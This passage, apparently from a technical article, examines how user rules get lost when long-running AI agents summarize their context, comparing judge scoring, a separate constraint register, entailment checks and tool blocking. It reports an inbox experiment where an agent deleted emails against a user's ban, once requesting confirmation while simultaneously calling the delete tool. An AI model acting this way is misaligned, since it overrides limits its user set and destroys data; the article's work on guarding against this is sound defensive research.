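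Because the scores are averaged, Slipstream can also accept a summary in which the judge has detected a loss. The judge's prompt says a summary that lacks some key information should get 4 to 6 points for information. If it gets 4 for information and 10 for the plan, the average is 7 and the system accepts it. To protect instructions, Slipstream would need to check each summary separately against the list of rules and reject any summary that fails, regardless of its other scores.

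### Keeping rules in a separate register

Another approach is to store the rules separately, so that keeping them doesn't depend on the summarizer. The extractor proposed by Wang and colleagues uses a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrives. When the model finds an instruction meant to last, it writes a one-sentence version and copies a short piece of the message as evidence. The software stores these entries in a register and adds it after every summary.

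| Type of history | Inserted constraints in the summary | Inserted constraints in the register | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the register added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Web research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The extractor took 0.03 seconds per 100,000 tokens on the research histories, which contain one user message each, and up to 12.93 seconds on the chats, which average 257 user messages. That is little time for a large improvement, and a detector with the rates reported so far could hardly match that improvement by flagging faulty summaries afterward.

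*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes combining a register of constraints with a check that looks for each one in the summary and blocks or repairs the summary if any is missing. But if the software always adds the whole register to the summary, a simple text comparison can confirm that every entry is there. A detector is then more useful for finding errors in the register.

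Some rules never get into the register. At the average retention rate of 93%, and with independent errors, all six email rules would be registered only 65% of the time (0.93^6). Constraints on actions, such as R2, had the lowest retention rate, 88.2% on average. The extractor also discards doubtful cases and instructions that apply only to the current task. If the user wants a one-time cleanup, R1 would be discarded for that reason, and its exception would depend entirely on the summary. The extractor takes rules only from user messages, so it would also miss rules in a document that the user asked the agent to follow.

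An entry can also be wrong, because the extractor rewrites each rule. It could turn R1 into "Archive newsletters older than 30 days", which is the same loss the register is meant to prevent. An entailment model could catch this by comparing the entry with the user's whole message in both directions. The copied evidence isn't enough because it may stop before the exception. Entailment models are suited to short texts, which the entry and message usually are, and the software needs to run this check only once per entry.

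Wang and colleagues describe how the extractor adds entries but not how it removes them. If the user lifts a ban, the old entry would stay in the register and return after every compaction. The software therefore needs to record changes as described above. It still needs a support check, because the register can contain "do not delete" while the summary above it includes "delete the remaining promotions".

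### When restoring the rule isn't enough

Restating a lost instruction does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. In the inbox experiment, restating it reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. In one of those 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and it eventually deleted eight emails.

Chen, by contrast, reports no violations when the software restored the rule word for word after compaction. One likely reason for the difference is that each of Chen's sessions ended with a single action, while the inbox agent could run for hundreds of steps. Chen's confidence interval allows a violation rate of up to 1.4%. If the rate were 1% for each risky action and the actions were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 13% after 14 actions.

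The faulty summary may also have contributed to some of the 13 failures. Wang and colleagues added the instruction to the user's next message but left the summary unchanged. In the example they print, the summary describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which contradicts the restated instruction. Replacing that description might have prevented some of the failures, but they did not test this.

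The surest protection for R2 is to block the delete tool until the user has confirmed. This would stop an unapproved deletion even if both the summarizer and the detector had failed, but it doesn't help with rules such as R6, which no tool can enforce.
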